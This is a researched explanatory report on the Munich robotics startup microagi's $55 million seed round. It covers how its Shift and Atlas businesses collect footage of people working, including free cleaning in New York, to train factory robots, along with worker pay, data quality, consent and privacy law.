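# microagi's $55 million round and the training of factory robots on footage of people at work

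## What microagi is, what it raised and what it sells

microagi is a robotics company in Munich. It collects recordings of people doing physical work and uses them to prepare robots for jobs in factories. It runs two businesses. Shift, its data arm, pays people to film themselves working and sells the recordings to laboratories that develop AI for robots. Atlas, its service for manufacturers, records one job in a customer's factory, adapts an existing AI model to that job and installs a robot to do it. (Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot of the same name is unrelated.) On July 16, 2026 the company announced that it had raised $55 million in a seed round, usually a startup's first large sale of shares to outside investors.

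### The round and the company

The venture capital firm Hummingbird led the round, and Northzone, LocalGlobe, Village Global and redalpine also invested. microagi did not disclose its valuation, according to The Next Web's *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots*, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the company the investors bought.

microagi calls this the largest seed round in German history. Semafor's *Robot-data startup raises largest seed round ever in Germany* (2026) and Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised redalpine, both attribute the record to the company, and neither gives an earlier round for comparison. "Seed" is also a label that founders and investors choose for themselves, with no fixed size attached. German robotics firms have raised far more at later stages. Five weeks before microagi's announcement, Neura Robotics closed a round that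 could reach $1.4 billion, the largest financing of any kind in Germany according to GTAI's *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026), a notice from the federal trade promotion agency.

Bercan Kilic, microagi's chief executive, told the startup news site Tech.eu that the company had spent only five days fundraising in total, two on an earlier "pre-seed" round and three on this one. He said investors had already been following its work for months. The pre-seed round raised $7 million, according to Standout, a recruitment site.

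Most reports in July gave the company's age as about ten months, which would mean it started in September 2025. According to Standout, Kilic founded it in June 2025 and Anton Poletaev joined as a co-founder in September, so the company may be counting from the later date. Kilic came from Formula 1. The Next Web describes him as an aerodynamics designer at Red Bull Racing, while Standout describes him as a former technical marketing engineer. Poletaev had worked at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. Raising.fi's *Munich's Microagi Raises $55 Million in Record-Breaking Seed Round* lists two more co-founders, chief technology officer Nico Nussbaum and chief operating officer Yoan Iliev, who had been an engineer with the Mercedes team.

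microagi has its head office in Munich, a research center in Zurich and offices in London and New York. The Next Web gives 37 employees at microagi and about 75 at Shift, while *Why we invested in microagi*, by the investor redalpine, puts the team at around ninety. microagi plans to spend the new money on computing power, a larger network of people filming for Shift and more staff in the United States.

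In July 2026 the factory business was still small. SiliconANGLE's *Microagi nabs $55M to teach factory robots how to work* (2026), drawing on a Business Insider interview, reported that five companies were collecting data through Atlas and that one of them was preparing to put robots into a factory. The customers are in the automotive, logistics and food industries, and microagi has not named them. Kilic told The Next Web that anything under 20 million robots deployed within five years would be "a big failure". China installed about 295,000 factory robots in 2024, or 54% of the world's total, which puts the total near 546,000. Deploying 20 million in five years would mean an average of four million a year, more than seven times that total.

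### How a robot learns from examples

Most factory robots run programs that an engineer wrote. For an arm that stacks boxes, the engineer specifies a series of positions, the speed of travel between them and when the gripper closes. The arm then repeats the sequence with great precision for years, as long as every box arrives in the same place. Factories build fixtures and feeders to ensure this. If a robot has to handle a cable that hangs differently each time, its program will fail unless somebody has foreseen the case and written code for it. The American startup Physical Intelligence likewise complains that existing robots do one task in one setting and cope only with small changes (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

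A robot model replaces the handwritten sequence. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes images from the robot's cameras, and usually an instruction such as "put the bracket in the tray", and computes the robot's next few movements. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats several times a second. Because the network computes each movement from the current image, the robot adjusts its reach when a bracket lies ten centimeters further left, and nobody has to change any code.

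Most current robot models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and language and output actions. Microsoft's Rho-alpha also takes in touch. SiliconANGLE's *Sereact raises $110M to scale AI ‘robotic brain’* (2026) describes the commercial appeal of a model sold by the German company Sereact, which lets an operator move a warehouse robot to a new task with an instruction in ordinary language. Robots of this kind are still rare in production. According to redalpine, microagi estimates that only a few hundred robots worldwide do real work under the control of learned models, and that the largest single installation has about a dozen. Both firms have an interest in portraying the market as open, and the count depends on what qualifies as real work.

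The network's adjustable numbers get their values in training. In imitation learning, the training material consists of demonstrations. Each demonstration is a recording that pairs what the cameras showed at a given moment, the observation *o*, with what the demonstrator did next, the action *a*. Training software feeds *o* and the instruction *l* into the network π, compares the predicted action π(*o*, *l*) with the recorded one, and changes the numbers slightly so that the two come closer. In the simplest version it minimizes the average, over all recorded moments, of

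‖π(*o*, *l*) − *a*‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action.

A robot trained by imitation can drift away from its task, which is a well-known weakness of the method. A small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstrator was ever in. The network has no examples of that position, so its next error tends to be larger. Recordings of people or robots recovering from slips reduce the problem. According to redalpine, microagi deliberately includes failures when it trains a robot in its workshop.

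The formula requires an action for every image, and developers have two main ways of getting one. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while the robot logs its own joint positions, so the robot can execute the recorded actions directly. 1X has used teleoperation to train its humanoid NEO for household chores, according to The Robot Report. Teleoperation is expensive because every hour of data ties up a robot and an operator. Ciupek (2026) notes in *Data Factories*, an article on how China trains humanoid robots, that even with help from AI, a human usually still has to demonstrate the task.

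The alternative is egocentric video, recorded by a camera that the worker wears and showing roughly what the worker sees. It can be recorded in any kitchen or workshop without a robot, but it contains no robot actions. Software has to estimate where the hands were and convert their motion into movements that a particular gripper can make, a step known as retargeting. A two-fingered gripper cannot do everything a hand can, and a camera on the head sits in a different place from the cameras on a robot. Researchers call such differences the embodiment gap. Shift has built its business on expecting cheaper and more varied recordings to outweigh what the conversion loses.

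Developers generally train robot models in two stages. Pretraining uses a large and varied collection of data to give the network general abilities, such as recognizing and grasping objects. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of recordings from one job. Kilic compares the process to hiring for a factory job, which an adult learns in a week and a child may never learn. He told The Next Web that existing robot models are still children.

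### The missing internet of movement

Developers pretrain language models on text that people had already put online, but no comparable stock of recorded movement exists. SiliconANGLE points out that the web has plenty of video of people but little that shows hands folding, sorting or cleaning. Developers also need good lighting and a full view of the arms and hands to turn footage into movement data. Ordinary video doesn't record how hard a hand presses, either.

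Robots need varied training data as well as a lot of it, so even ten thousand recordings at the same sink would not help much. Kim (2026), in *Raised 80 billion won in Just 10 Months Since Founding*, gives the example of dishwashing, where the cups, the sink and the objects in the way differ from one kitchen to the next, so a robot trained only on standardized laboratory data struggles in a real kitchen.

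Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, described the shortage as a "100,000-year data gap" in *Science Robotics* in 2025, a figure The Next Web cites in its report on microagi. It refers to the time a person would need to read the text used to train a language model. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A large language model may train on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments it processes, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to read them.

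Shift's network looks small beside that. It pays more than 20,000 people in 15 countries, according to The Next Web. If 20,000 people each filmed eight hours a day without a day off, they would need 15 years to record 100,000 years of work, or 876 million hours.

The comparison is crude, because an hour of video and an hour of reading carry different information, and because a robot that only packs boxes may need far less data than a model that answers questions on anything. It is still unclear how much footage is enough. Kilic told The Next Web that robotics is at its "GPT-2 moment", a reference to OpenAI's 2019 language model. He meant that developers have not yet worked out how to make robots reliably better by adding data and computing power, though he thinks they are close.

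Many of those who describe the shortage of training data also sell it, including Kilic and microagi's rival Maxinsights. Dina (2026), in *Maxinsights*, reported that the company turns footage of 5,000 contractors doing chores into training data and makes the same comparison with the internet. Physical Intelligence is a more useful source because it develops models and has to pay for its data. It too has named the lack of large-scale recordings across many tasks and robots as one of its biggest problems.

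### How Shift, Atlas and Alexandria fit together

Kilic describes Shift as a detour from microagi's original plan, which was only to install robots in factories. He says the plan changed when the team found that most robot models were not good enough to start from. Earlier descriptions of the company put the data first. MicroAGI, as it then called itself, said its mission was to build the world's most ambitious "RGB-D" dataset, meaning color images that also record the distance to each point. Standout's profile, which lists only the $7 million, calls it a builder of data infrastructure. Northzone's *microagi*, a short profile by one of the investors, introduces "a robotics deployment company". The accounts are compatible if the plan changed within the first few months, but they also suggest that the company has changed how it describes itself over time.

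The two businesses are linked by an exchange with laboratories. "We provide the labs with data, they provide us with models," Kilic told The Next Web. Shift's recordings go to laboratories that pretrain general robot models. microagi gets models from laboratories, and Atlas fine-tunes them for its customers. Kilic declined to name the partners that supply the models, but redalpine, an investor, says on its website that models and computing power come from Nvidia and Google Cloud and robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Semafor reports that UBTech, also Chinese, supplies robots too, and that microagi buys the robots and leases them to the factories.

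Atlas adds recordings from the customer's own production line, which Shift cannot supply. Chowdhry explains in *microagi Raises $55 Million Seed Funding To Scale Atlas Robotics Deployment Platform* that a robot may manage most of a task soon after installation and then fail on an unusual material or a slightly different machine. redalpine argues that data from the customer's factory usually determines whether a robot gets from about 95% to real reliability. At 95%, a workstation that handles 1,000 parts a day would need a person to step in 50 times a day.

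Alexandria is microagi's own collection of recordings, which redalpine describes as a growing record of physical work in homes, on farms and in factories. redalpine considers it the company's main advantage because competitors can buy the same robots and license the same models. In its essay, redalpine does not name Shift or say how much of the collection comes from factories.

The most widely reported Shift footage shows housework, much of it from an offer of free apartment cleaning in New York, so its path to a car plant is partly indirect. A laboratory buys recordings of people wiping, folding and picking things up, its model gets better at handling objects in general, and Atlas later adapts that model or a similar one to a factory job. If the laboratory has exclusive rights to a recording, as Semafor reports for some of the data, an Atlas customer benefits this way only if Atlas uses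 that laboratory's model. microagi also claims a more direct path. Kilic told Semafor that the company's data helps shape the "brains" of the robots it installs, and Northzone writes that Atlas draws on the company's own data when it fine-tunes. Neither gives a figure for how much footage of housework improves a factory robot.

Kilic told Tech.eu that customers keep ownership of their data and models, and he contrasted microagi with companies that use customer data to improve shared models. On its page about microagi, redalpine also promises that the data stays entirely with the customer, but adds that every deployment feeds back into Alexandria. Both statements can be true only if something other than the customer's recordings flows back, perhaps general know-how or recordings that microagi makes when it rebuilds a workstation in its Munich workshop. Neither source specifies what flows back,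 and a manufacturer with trade secrets on its production line would want that spelled out in its contract.

### Whether microagi trains its own models

The Next Web, SiliconANGLE and redalpine all state that microagi builds neither robots nor models. But a week after the funding announcement, Tech.eu reported a collaboration with Google Cloud and quoted Kilic, who said that microagi collects data and goes on to "train foundation models on large-scale compute infrastructure" before it fine-tunes them for customers. Foundation models are large pretrained models that can serve as the starting point for many tasks, and the earlier reports said microagi obtains them from others. The Tech.eu article also mentions robots that come with "microagi models" already installed. *SLS Client Hummingbird Ventures Leads Microagi’s $55MM Seed Round*, a notice from the lead investor's law firm, Silicon Legal,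 says that microagi develops humanoid robots. This doesn't match any other source and is probably a loose summary.

The conflict may come partly from the word "build". A company can train a network from scratch, or it can take a model someone else has published, continue the broad training on thousands of hours of its own recordings, and then fine-tune the result for one job. An engineer could fairly call the second approach training a foundation model, while an investor could fairly say that the company builds no models.

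microagi's computing equipment suggests that it does more than fine-tune models. Its Google Cloud agreement covers Nvidia systems that join 72 processors in one rack, whereas adapting a published robot model to one task can take as little as a single processor. microagi has also advertised a research fellowship with up to $2 million in computing power for each fellow. Neither fact is conclusive, because processing large amounts of video also takes a lot of computing, and research fellows may work on many things. Most plausibly, microagi starts from other companies' models, trains them further on its own data, and does not sell a general model of its own.

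If microagi develops foundation models, it will compete with its partners, the laboratories that buy Shift's recordings and supply Atlas with models. Customers would then have reason to ask whether Atlas still picks the best model available, as microagi promises, or favors microagi's own.

### From a filmed worker to a working robot

On either reading, the work runs through the same seven steps, and a mistake at an early one can reach the factory floor.

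1. Shift recruits someone who does physical work and pays that person to record it, or it offers residents a free service, such as cleaning, in exchange for filming the worker who provides it.
2. The worker consents to the recording, and so does anyone else who may come into view.
3. The worker does the job while wearing a camera, in some cases with gloves whose sensors measure force.
4. Software sorts the footage, estimates the position of the hands in each frame and converts their motion into movements that a robot could make.
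5. A laboratory, or microagi itself, pretrains a robot model on recordings of many people and tasks, often together with data from teleoperation.
6. microagi's engineers record the job in the customer's factory, choose a robot and fine-tune the model on the new recordings.
7. The engineers test the robot, move it to the production line and stop it when it fails, and the recordings of those failures go into the next round of training.

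## Finding people to film their work, and paying them

A company that wants footage of people at work can pay them to film themselves, give away a service and film the person who performs it, or record employees in a factory. microagi does all three, the first two through Shift and the last through Atlas. Paying people to film themselves brings in the most hours for the least money. A free service costs far more per hour, but it takes the camera into a new home at every visit. Factory recordings show skilled workers doing the exact job the robot will have to do, but little else.

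### Free cleaning in New York

On May 28, 2026, Shift began offering free apartment cleaning to New York residents who would let it film the cleaners. The launch video went viral, and within a day Harry Kilberg, Shift's general manager for the United States, claimed "thousands and thousands of bookings", according to Semafor's *AI startup offers free home cleaning to train robots* (2026). Semafor does not give the number of completed cleanings. *I let robot-trainers clean my apartment for free* (Chandonnet, 2026), a first-hand account for Business Insider, reports that the slots filled quickly and that Shift still had none available a week later.

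An appointment lasts up to two hours. *AI Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning for Data*, in the cleaning trade magazine Cleanfax, lists scrubbing bathrooms, mopping floors, organizing kitchens and light decluttering among the tasks. The resident has to be at home to let the cleaners in and agree to the recording. Allowing for travel, a crew could clean perhaps three homes a day.

Two cleaners in their twenties came to Chandonnet's apartment wearing white polo shirts and baseball caps with cameras under the brims. They finished in 90 minutes, and Chandonnet's roommate later asked whether they had come at all. The cleaners who came to a Free Press reporter's home in Brooklyn were 20 and 21, arrived late and brought only disinfectant wipes. Shift's customer FAQ, *Get your chores done for free as training data in NYC*, says that the cleaners are independent professionals vetted by partner firms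 and that Shift does not employ them.

The quality of the cleaning matters for the data as well as for the resident. If a cleaner skips the corners, a robot trained on the footage may skip them too. But mediocre cleaning may be good enough for a laboratory that only wants its model to learn how hands grip cloths and bottles.

Both reporters also got an unannounced lunch from a private chef wearing a cap-mounted camera. Chandonnet learned of it ten minutes before the appointment and ate seared tuna with artichokes and asparagus. The chef brought the ingredients but used the pans, knives and plates in the apartment, so the footage showed a skilled cook working with unfamiliar equipment. In July Shift began offering free private chefs in San Francisco, which SiliconANGLE reports is meant to provide data for robotic cooking. CHIP Online's *Veri karşılığı hizmet dönemi* (2026) reported in late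 June that Shift was also bringing its free cleaning to Turkey.

Kilic told The Free Press that "all we care about is diversity", by which he meant different rooms, lighting, objects and hands. Free cleaning provides that variety because each visit brings a new floor plan and a different mess, but it is expensive. The Free Press heard that the people who provide the services earn about $30 an hour, so two cleaners booked for two hours would cost $120. If each films for 90 minutes, Shift gets three hours of footage at $40 an hour, before supplies and scheduling. Chandonnet doubted that a video of the apartment was worth the cost of the visit.

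Some of that cost may be advertising. According to Cleanfax, Ars Technica suggested that the free cleanings also help recruit people who film themselves for pay. Kilberg told Semafor that someone could combine the two by cleaning a neighbor's apartment for free and collecting pay from Shift for the recording. That would give Shift a second home to film without a professional crew.

### What Shift pays, and to how many people

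Shift offers people $20 an hour plus bonuses to film themselves, according to Cleanfax. It has promoted the app to universities, teachers, restaurants and delivery workers in New York, then in Boston, and has hinted at launches in London, Munich and Zurich. The $20 rate is for the US, and Shift may well pay less elsewhere.

The figure of more than 20,000 paid recorders and the other counts in the press all come from the company. Shift's website put the number at more than 10,000 "operators", who had together received over $5 million in the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. In late May Kilberg spoke of tens of thousands of people. Tech Brew's *The next AI gold rush is your laundry pile* also attributes that claim to Shift. The Next Web gave the 20,000 figure in July without citing an outside count. The numbers are consistent with fast growth, but none of these reports independently confirms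 them.

They also reveal little about how much footage Shift has. Five million dollars spread over 10,000 people is $500 each. At $20 an hour, that would buy 25 hours of filming per person (about two hours a week), or 250,000 hours in all. At $6 an hour, it would buy more than 800,000 hours.

Other companies' figures suggest that headcount is a poor guide to how much footage a supplier collects. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) reports that Awign, an Indian staffing platform, has a network of 1.5 million gig workers and captures over 1,000 hours of footage a day, or about two and a half seconds per worker. At micro1, a Californian rival of Shift, about 4,000 people send in more than 160,000 hours a month, or about 40 hours each, according to Yang's CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. A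 laboratory comparing suppliers would do better to ask how many hours each delivers, and from how many different homes and workplaces.

### Paying people to film themselves

micro1 sends each recruit headgear for a camera, filming instructions and a list of tasks such as cooking, gardening and pet care. Recruits have to switch between tasks and submit at least ten hours of video a week. They live in 71 countries, so the company gets thousands of different homes without sending anyone to visit them. Free cleaning could hardly match that volume. A crew of two that visited three homes a day, with both cameras running for the full two hours, would record about 260 hours in a month of 22 working days. Shift would need some 600 such crews to keep up with micro1.

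Yang reports that recorders earn $5 to $20 an hour, depending on where they live. Ravi Rajalingam, who founded the data company Objectways, told Yang that pay in American households can be triple that in India or Vietnam. Some of his customers accept the higher price because they expect to sell robots to Americans first, and an American kitchen or broom looks different from an Indian one.

micro1's *House Chores Video Assistant*, an advertisement that has since closed, offered a fixed $6 an hour for filming chores at home. Mindrift's *Get paid to record what you do every day* offers $6 in Latin America and $10 in the United States, and Mindrift's *Video recording project launching soon* announces a project at $5 to $15. Mindrift also wants recordings from people's jobs, in trades from car repair and plumbing to farming and warehouse work. That brings in skills that few people practice at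 home, and the recorder's employer is already paying for the tools and the training.

Even in the United States, people usually earn little from this filming. Reece Rogers, a writer for Wired, spent a week filming household tasks and talked about it in KAZU's *He filmed himself doing household tasks — for AI robots* (2026). Tech Brew reports that a Wired reporter who tried several platforms earned $21.55 in a week. Kled, another company that buys videos, says one truck driver makes up to $8,000 a month by filming potholes, but Tech Brew considers such cases exceptions.

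Hourly rates are lower in India but can compare well with local wages. *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes a housewife in Chennai who earns 250 rupees, a little over two dollars, for an hour of video that goes to Objectways. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked. A garment worker near Delhi who earns 18,500 rupees a month makes about 89 rupees an hour, assuming 26 eight-hour days.

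But the rate may not last. In May 2026 the San Francisco staffing company Instawork began recruiting stallholders at a market in Bengaluru, who wore iPhones on headbands while they served customers or sewed. Kava reports that Instawork promised them 300 rupees an hour for five hours a day, but within days most were getting 200, and some had heard of a rate of 100. They had no written contract. One grocer who had filmed for five days had been paid for two. Instawork replied that rates vary with time and place and that contributors review the rate before they accept work. The workers Kava interviewed said that nobody had warned them of the cut.

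Such recordings appeal to buyers because they show the grocer doing his actual work, with real customers and stock. He already earns his living from the shop, so the data company pays him only for the trouble of wearing the camera.

### Filming employees at a plant

Factories can supply footage that households can't. Their employees repeat the same job all day, often with years of practice, and use the machines and materials that a robot would have to handle. Atlas records with dedicated hardware, according to SiliconANGLE. The drawback of factory footage is its lack of variety. A thousand hours recorded at one workstation may train a robot to work very well there but help it little anywhere else.

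Data companies have gone into Indian factories on a larger scale. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers are wearing cameras. The employer already pays the workers, so the data company needs to offer something only to the employer. Egolab.AI, a startup that supplied head cameras, offered manufacturers free "efficiency reports" made from the same footage. According to a sample report, workers spent 51% of their idle time socializing.

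The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 workers at two garment factories that tried Egolab's cameras for two weeks in March and April 2026. The workers received a carton of mango drink. Supervisors could not or would not say what the recordings were for, and the headsets grew hot and gave people headaches. Some workers repeatedly took the headsets off and put them back on to spoil the footage. A manager at one factory said that no worker wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift. According to GoodElectronics, a network that campaigns on labor conditions, a Guardian investigation found that other factories took money to take part in such projects. *IPR affiliate Madhumita Dutta quoted in The Guardian* (2026), from Ohio State's Institute for Population Research, also describes Indian factory workers who had to film without extra pay.

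Not paying workers extra for filming turned out to be a false economy. A bonus of half their wage of 89 rupees an hour would have cost about 45 rupees (roughly 50 US cents) an hour. That is less than any of the rates advertised for filming at home, and it might have bought full shifts of usable footage. The heat, the headaches and the suspicion about the purpose of the filming would have needed other remedies.

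microagi has the same problem to solve at its customers' plants, with higher wages. Neither SiliconANGLE nor The Next Web reports whether employees who record for Atlas get anything extra. A factory that wants the robot can order its staff to wear cameras, but it cannot easily order them to work naturally while they do.

### What a usable hour costs

Rajalingam told Yang that only about half of the footage Objectways' contractors submit is usable. Buyers want good light, a clear view of the hands and continuous activity. When a recorder looks up from the chopping board, the hands leave the picture and that footage can't be used. Objectways' app then sounds an alert, "hands not detected", so the recorder can correct the camera angle while still filming.

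The cost of usable footage and the worker's earnings depend on how much footage the company accepts and whether it pays for the rest. Suppose it pays $6 an hour and accepts half the footage. If it also pays for rejected footage, each usable hour costs $12. If it pays only for accepted footage, each usable hour costs $6, but the worker has to film for two hours to earn that, which is $3 per hour filmed. If setting up and uploading take another 15 minutes for each hour filmed, the worker earns $2.40 per hour of work.

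Many advertisements promise pay only for approved footage. Workstream, which makes hiring software, offered Americans $17 per approved hour on aijobs.app. *Part-time Video Data Contributor*, an advertisement on the job board of the venture firm Basis Set, lists nearly the same tasks but offers $2 for each of the first ten hours, approved or not, and then $3 per approved hour. On the job platform Handshake, another company offered $10 per approved hour to people in the United States outside Texas, Washington and Illinois, three states with laws on biometric data. The table applies Objectways' acceptance rate of one half to each offer, though the real rates may be higher or lower.

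| Offer | Advertised rate | Worker's pay per hour filmed | Pay cost of a usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindrift, Latin America | $6, accepted tasks only | $3.00 | $6 |
| Mindrift, United States | $10, accepted tasks only | $5.00 | $10 |
| Handshake listing, United States | $10 per approved hour | $5.00 | $10 |
| aijobs.app listing, United States | $17 per approved hour | $8.50 | $17 |
| Basis Set listing, first ten hours | $2, approved or not | $2.00 | $4 |
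| Basis Set listing, after ten hours | $3 per approved hour | $1.50 | $3 |

On the same assumption, the $40 hour from a free cleaning becomes $80, because Shift presumably pays its cleaners for the whole visit.

A company that pays only for approved footage has less reason to reduce rejections, though the arrangement looks cheaper for the buyer. If the instructions are unclear or the reviewers inconsistent, workers have to refilm without pay. Those who can earn more elsewhere will leave, and those who stay have good reason to film only what has passed before. A company that pays for rejected time loses $6 with every wasted hour, so it will soon want an app that warns people when their hands are out of view. It also needs protection against people who leave the camera running while they do nothing. The Basis Set listing offers a compromise, since the first ten paid hours give a beginner time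 to learn what the reviewers want.

### Staged and repetitive footage

Footage can pass every check for light and hands and still be poor training material if it has too little variety. At an Objectways studio in Tamil Nadu, AFP watched a 21-year-old engineering graduate film herself folding a towel on a bed in a model apartment. She makes about 90 four-minute videos a day, or six hours of footage, and changes where on the bed she folds the towel. The company changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming. In a month of 22 working days, she would produce 132 hours of footage on the same bed. A cleaning crew that recorded three hours per visit would film in 44 homes to produce the same amount.

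Instawork has also advertised for people to work in rented apartments in Bengaluru at 25,000 rupees a month. According to Kava, the workers follow a script, announce each action aloud and repeat the same task for an entire shift. These sessions are easy to supervise and label, and the repetition helps if a laboratory wants to teach a robot a single task such as folding towels. They are a poor substitute for footage of an ordinary day, when workers get interrupted, drop things and have to search for the right lid.

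Some staging comes from the instructions. micro1 asked its recorders for a "clean and tidy space", which helps the software find hands but also leads people to wipe counters that are already clean. Mindrift requires footage of a trade to come from a real workplace and forbids home spaces set up to look like one. A buyer can look for signs of staging in the recordings, such as a cloth that stays white or a person who unfolds the laundry as soon as it is folded. These signs are much harder to hide if the buyer asks for uncut video that includes the minutes before and after the task.

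Repetition is easier to measure. Software can group images that show the same room, so the buyer can count rooms, people and objects as well as hours. A contract can cap the hours the buyer will accept from any one home. Pay rates can discourage variety. Another Handshake listing offered $7.25 for the first hour of video each day, $8 for the second and $9 for each hour after that, which rewards people for filming longer in the same kitchen.

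Buying from several suppliers doesn't guarantee variety either. Qanat, a subcontractor in Andhra Pradesh with 2,000 contributors, supplies recordings to about a dozen larger data firms, according to AFP. A laboratory that orders from two of those firms could get footage of the same people in the same homes, and would have to compare the recordings to find out.

A laboratory cannot see rejections or unpaid retakes in the footage it receives, because the supplier has already removed the failures. It would have to ask how many hours were uploaded, accepted and paid for, and why the rest was rejected. Several uploads of the same task by the same person, followed by a single payment, would suggest unpaid retakes. An acceptance rate close to 100% may only mean that nobody is checking, so the laboratory would also need to review a random sample itself.

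## Getting consent and protecting the people on camera

A camera on a cleaner's cap films whatever the cleaner looks at, which may include a roommate's mail, a visitor at the door or a child doing homework. All of these people have a stake in the recording, even if only one person in the household booked the cleaning, and one adult generally cannot sign away another's rights. In a factory, the same camera films colleagues who never volunteered, and the employer has its own secrets to protect.

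### Who has to agree in a home

The person wearing the camera agrees to a recording of their hands, the way they move and, if the microphone is on, their voice. People who are paid to film themselves chose that job. A cleaner from one of Shift's partner firms may have less choice if refusing the camera means losing the work.

The householder agrees to a recording of the home, but that consent covers only what they knew would be filmed. For example, someone who has agreed to filming of the bathroom floor hasn't yet agreed to filming of a chef making lunch if no one told them a chef was coming.

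Roommates need to give their own permission for their rooms and belongings, and parents decide for young children. Visitors are the hardest to deal with because they have signed nothing and may not notice a camera under the brim of a cap. The simplest remedy is for the person filming to stop when someone walks in and delete the last few seconds. Footage from a free cleaning costs roughly $40 an hour, so losing five minutes would cost Shift about $3.

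### Where the footage goes

microagi anonymizes the recordings it sells, according to Semafor, and also uses some in its own research lab. A resident therefore has to trust the buyers as well as Shift. At launch Shift claimed to blur personal details before uploading the footage, Moneywise reports. That order matters, because if blurring happens only after the upload, a clear version sits on the company's servers, where employees can view it and hackers can steal it.

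Moneywise found it unclear whether a resident could have a recording removed from training, and noted that the data could be sold if the company failed. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, for example, its customers' data went to a new owner as part of a $305 million deal. A promise never to sell identifiable footage protects people better if it also binds whoever buys the company.

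The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objects to the exchange itself. EPIC's *Why an AI company cleaned my New York City apartment for free* (2026), a post with excerpts from a BBC report, quotes its program director Calli Schroeder, who called the offer "a diabolically creative way to sell privacy invasion". Schroeder argued that people badly underestimate how much sensitive information a recording of a home contains, and that a free cleaning is "a pittance" next to what the data could earn. (Schroeder also raised the prospect of cleaners losing work.)

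microagi has been open about the exchange. In a launch post that Moneywise quotes, the company wrote that the value of the recording "is what funds the service", and Shift's website promised "no catch", according to SiliconANGLE. This answers a charge of deception better than it answers Schroeder. A resident who knows that the footage has value still doesn't know how many laboratories will buy it or what they will pay. On the other hand, a single apartment is worth little to a laboratory, and most of the value comes from combining thousands of them.

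In *Why Getting Paid for Your Data Is a Bad Deal* (2020), published years before Shift existed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, opposed companies paying people for personal data. It argued that privacy is a right and that the payments would be small, and it wanted stronger privacy laws instead. The objection is stronger for someone who films at home for $6 an hour because they need the money than for a New Yorker who wants their bathroom cleaned. Neither microagi's openness nor a higher payment helps a visitor who is filmed, since the visitor gets nothing and may not know about the deal.

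*Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the offer as a hazard because of the risks to privacy and consent, but records no harm. AI generated the entry's text from press coverage, so the entry is weak evidence for both the risks and the absence of harm.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including video. It applies to filming in EU homes, and CHIP Online reported in June that Shift had begun serving the European market. The regulation also applies to work that a company does through an office in the EU, even if the filming takes place elsewhere. If microagi's staff in Munich decide what Shift records in New York and what happens to the footage, the people filmed there probably have GDPR rights too.

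A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. The GDPR lists six, of which three are relevant to most of this footage:

- **Consent** has to be specific, informed and freely given. People can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing has to be as easy as agreeing.
- **A contract** justifies the use of data that the company needs to carry it out. This may cover someone whom Shift pays to film their own hands, but not that person's roommate.
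- **Legitimate interests** let a company act without consent if its reasons outweigh the privacy of those affected. Shops often justify security cameras this way. Filming a stranger in a friend's kitchen and selling the video would be much harder to justify, because few visitors expect it.

A pill bottle on the counter can reveal a person's illness, and a prayer mat can reveal their religion. Companies generally need explicit consent to use information this sensitive.

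The company also has to tell people who is filming them and why, how long it will keep the footage and who will receive it. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, that passengers have to get this information when the camera records them, so a company cannot send it later. For Shift, that suggests a notice on the apartment door and a visible label on the cap, with a link to the full policy.

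People can demand that a company erase their data if they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. The company normally has one month to respond. It must also tell everyone who received the data about the erasure, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so a laboratory that trained a model while the consent was valid did not break the law by doing so.

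The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI if they pass the usual balancing test. It would also give people an unconditional right to object. The changes would help Shift only if visitors knew about the recording in time to object.

### Recording in New York and the biometric states

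New York has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its eavesdropping law allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, so a cleaner can record a chat with the resident. But if the cleaner leaves the cap on the kitchen counter and goes to mop the bathroom while two roommates talk, neither roommate has consented, and the recording may be a crime. German law is stricter and prohibits people from secretly recording a private conversation even if they take part in it. For an app that operates in both places, the safest choice is to turn the microphone off.

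New York also lets people sue a business that uses their picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. A visitor might try such a suit if Shift sold footage that showed them recognizably, though most of these disputes have been about advertising and publicity.

Accepting an app's terms may not be enough under federal law either. In May 2026 a software developer's blog quoted a statement about complaints against companies that had sold an advertising service called Active Listening (Willison, 2026). The companies claimed that consumers had opted in by accepting mandatory terms of service. According to the statement, that is not valid consent to the use of voice data from inside people's homes, and such use would violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The point about voice data was hypothetical because the service had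 not worked as advertised. Shift's cleaning customers, by contrast, book a visit knowing that a camera will come. The main question for them is whether they understood that the footage would later be sold and used for training, and whether anyone asked the other people in the home.

Illinois has the best-known US law on biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify a person. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law doesn't cover ordinary photographs. But software that turns footage into robot movements measures the position of each finger joint, and a plaintiff could argue that this is a scan of hand geometry. Judges might reject the argument if the measurements cannot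 identify anyone. Data companies face a further risk because the law bans selling biometric identifiers, even with consent.

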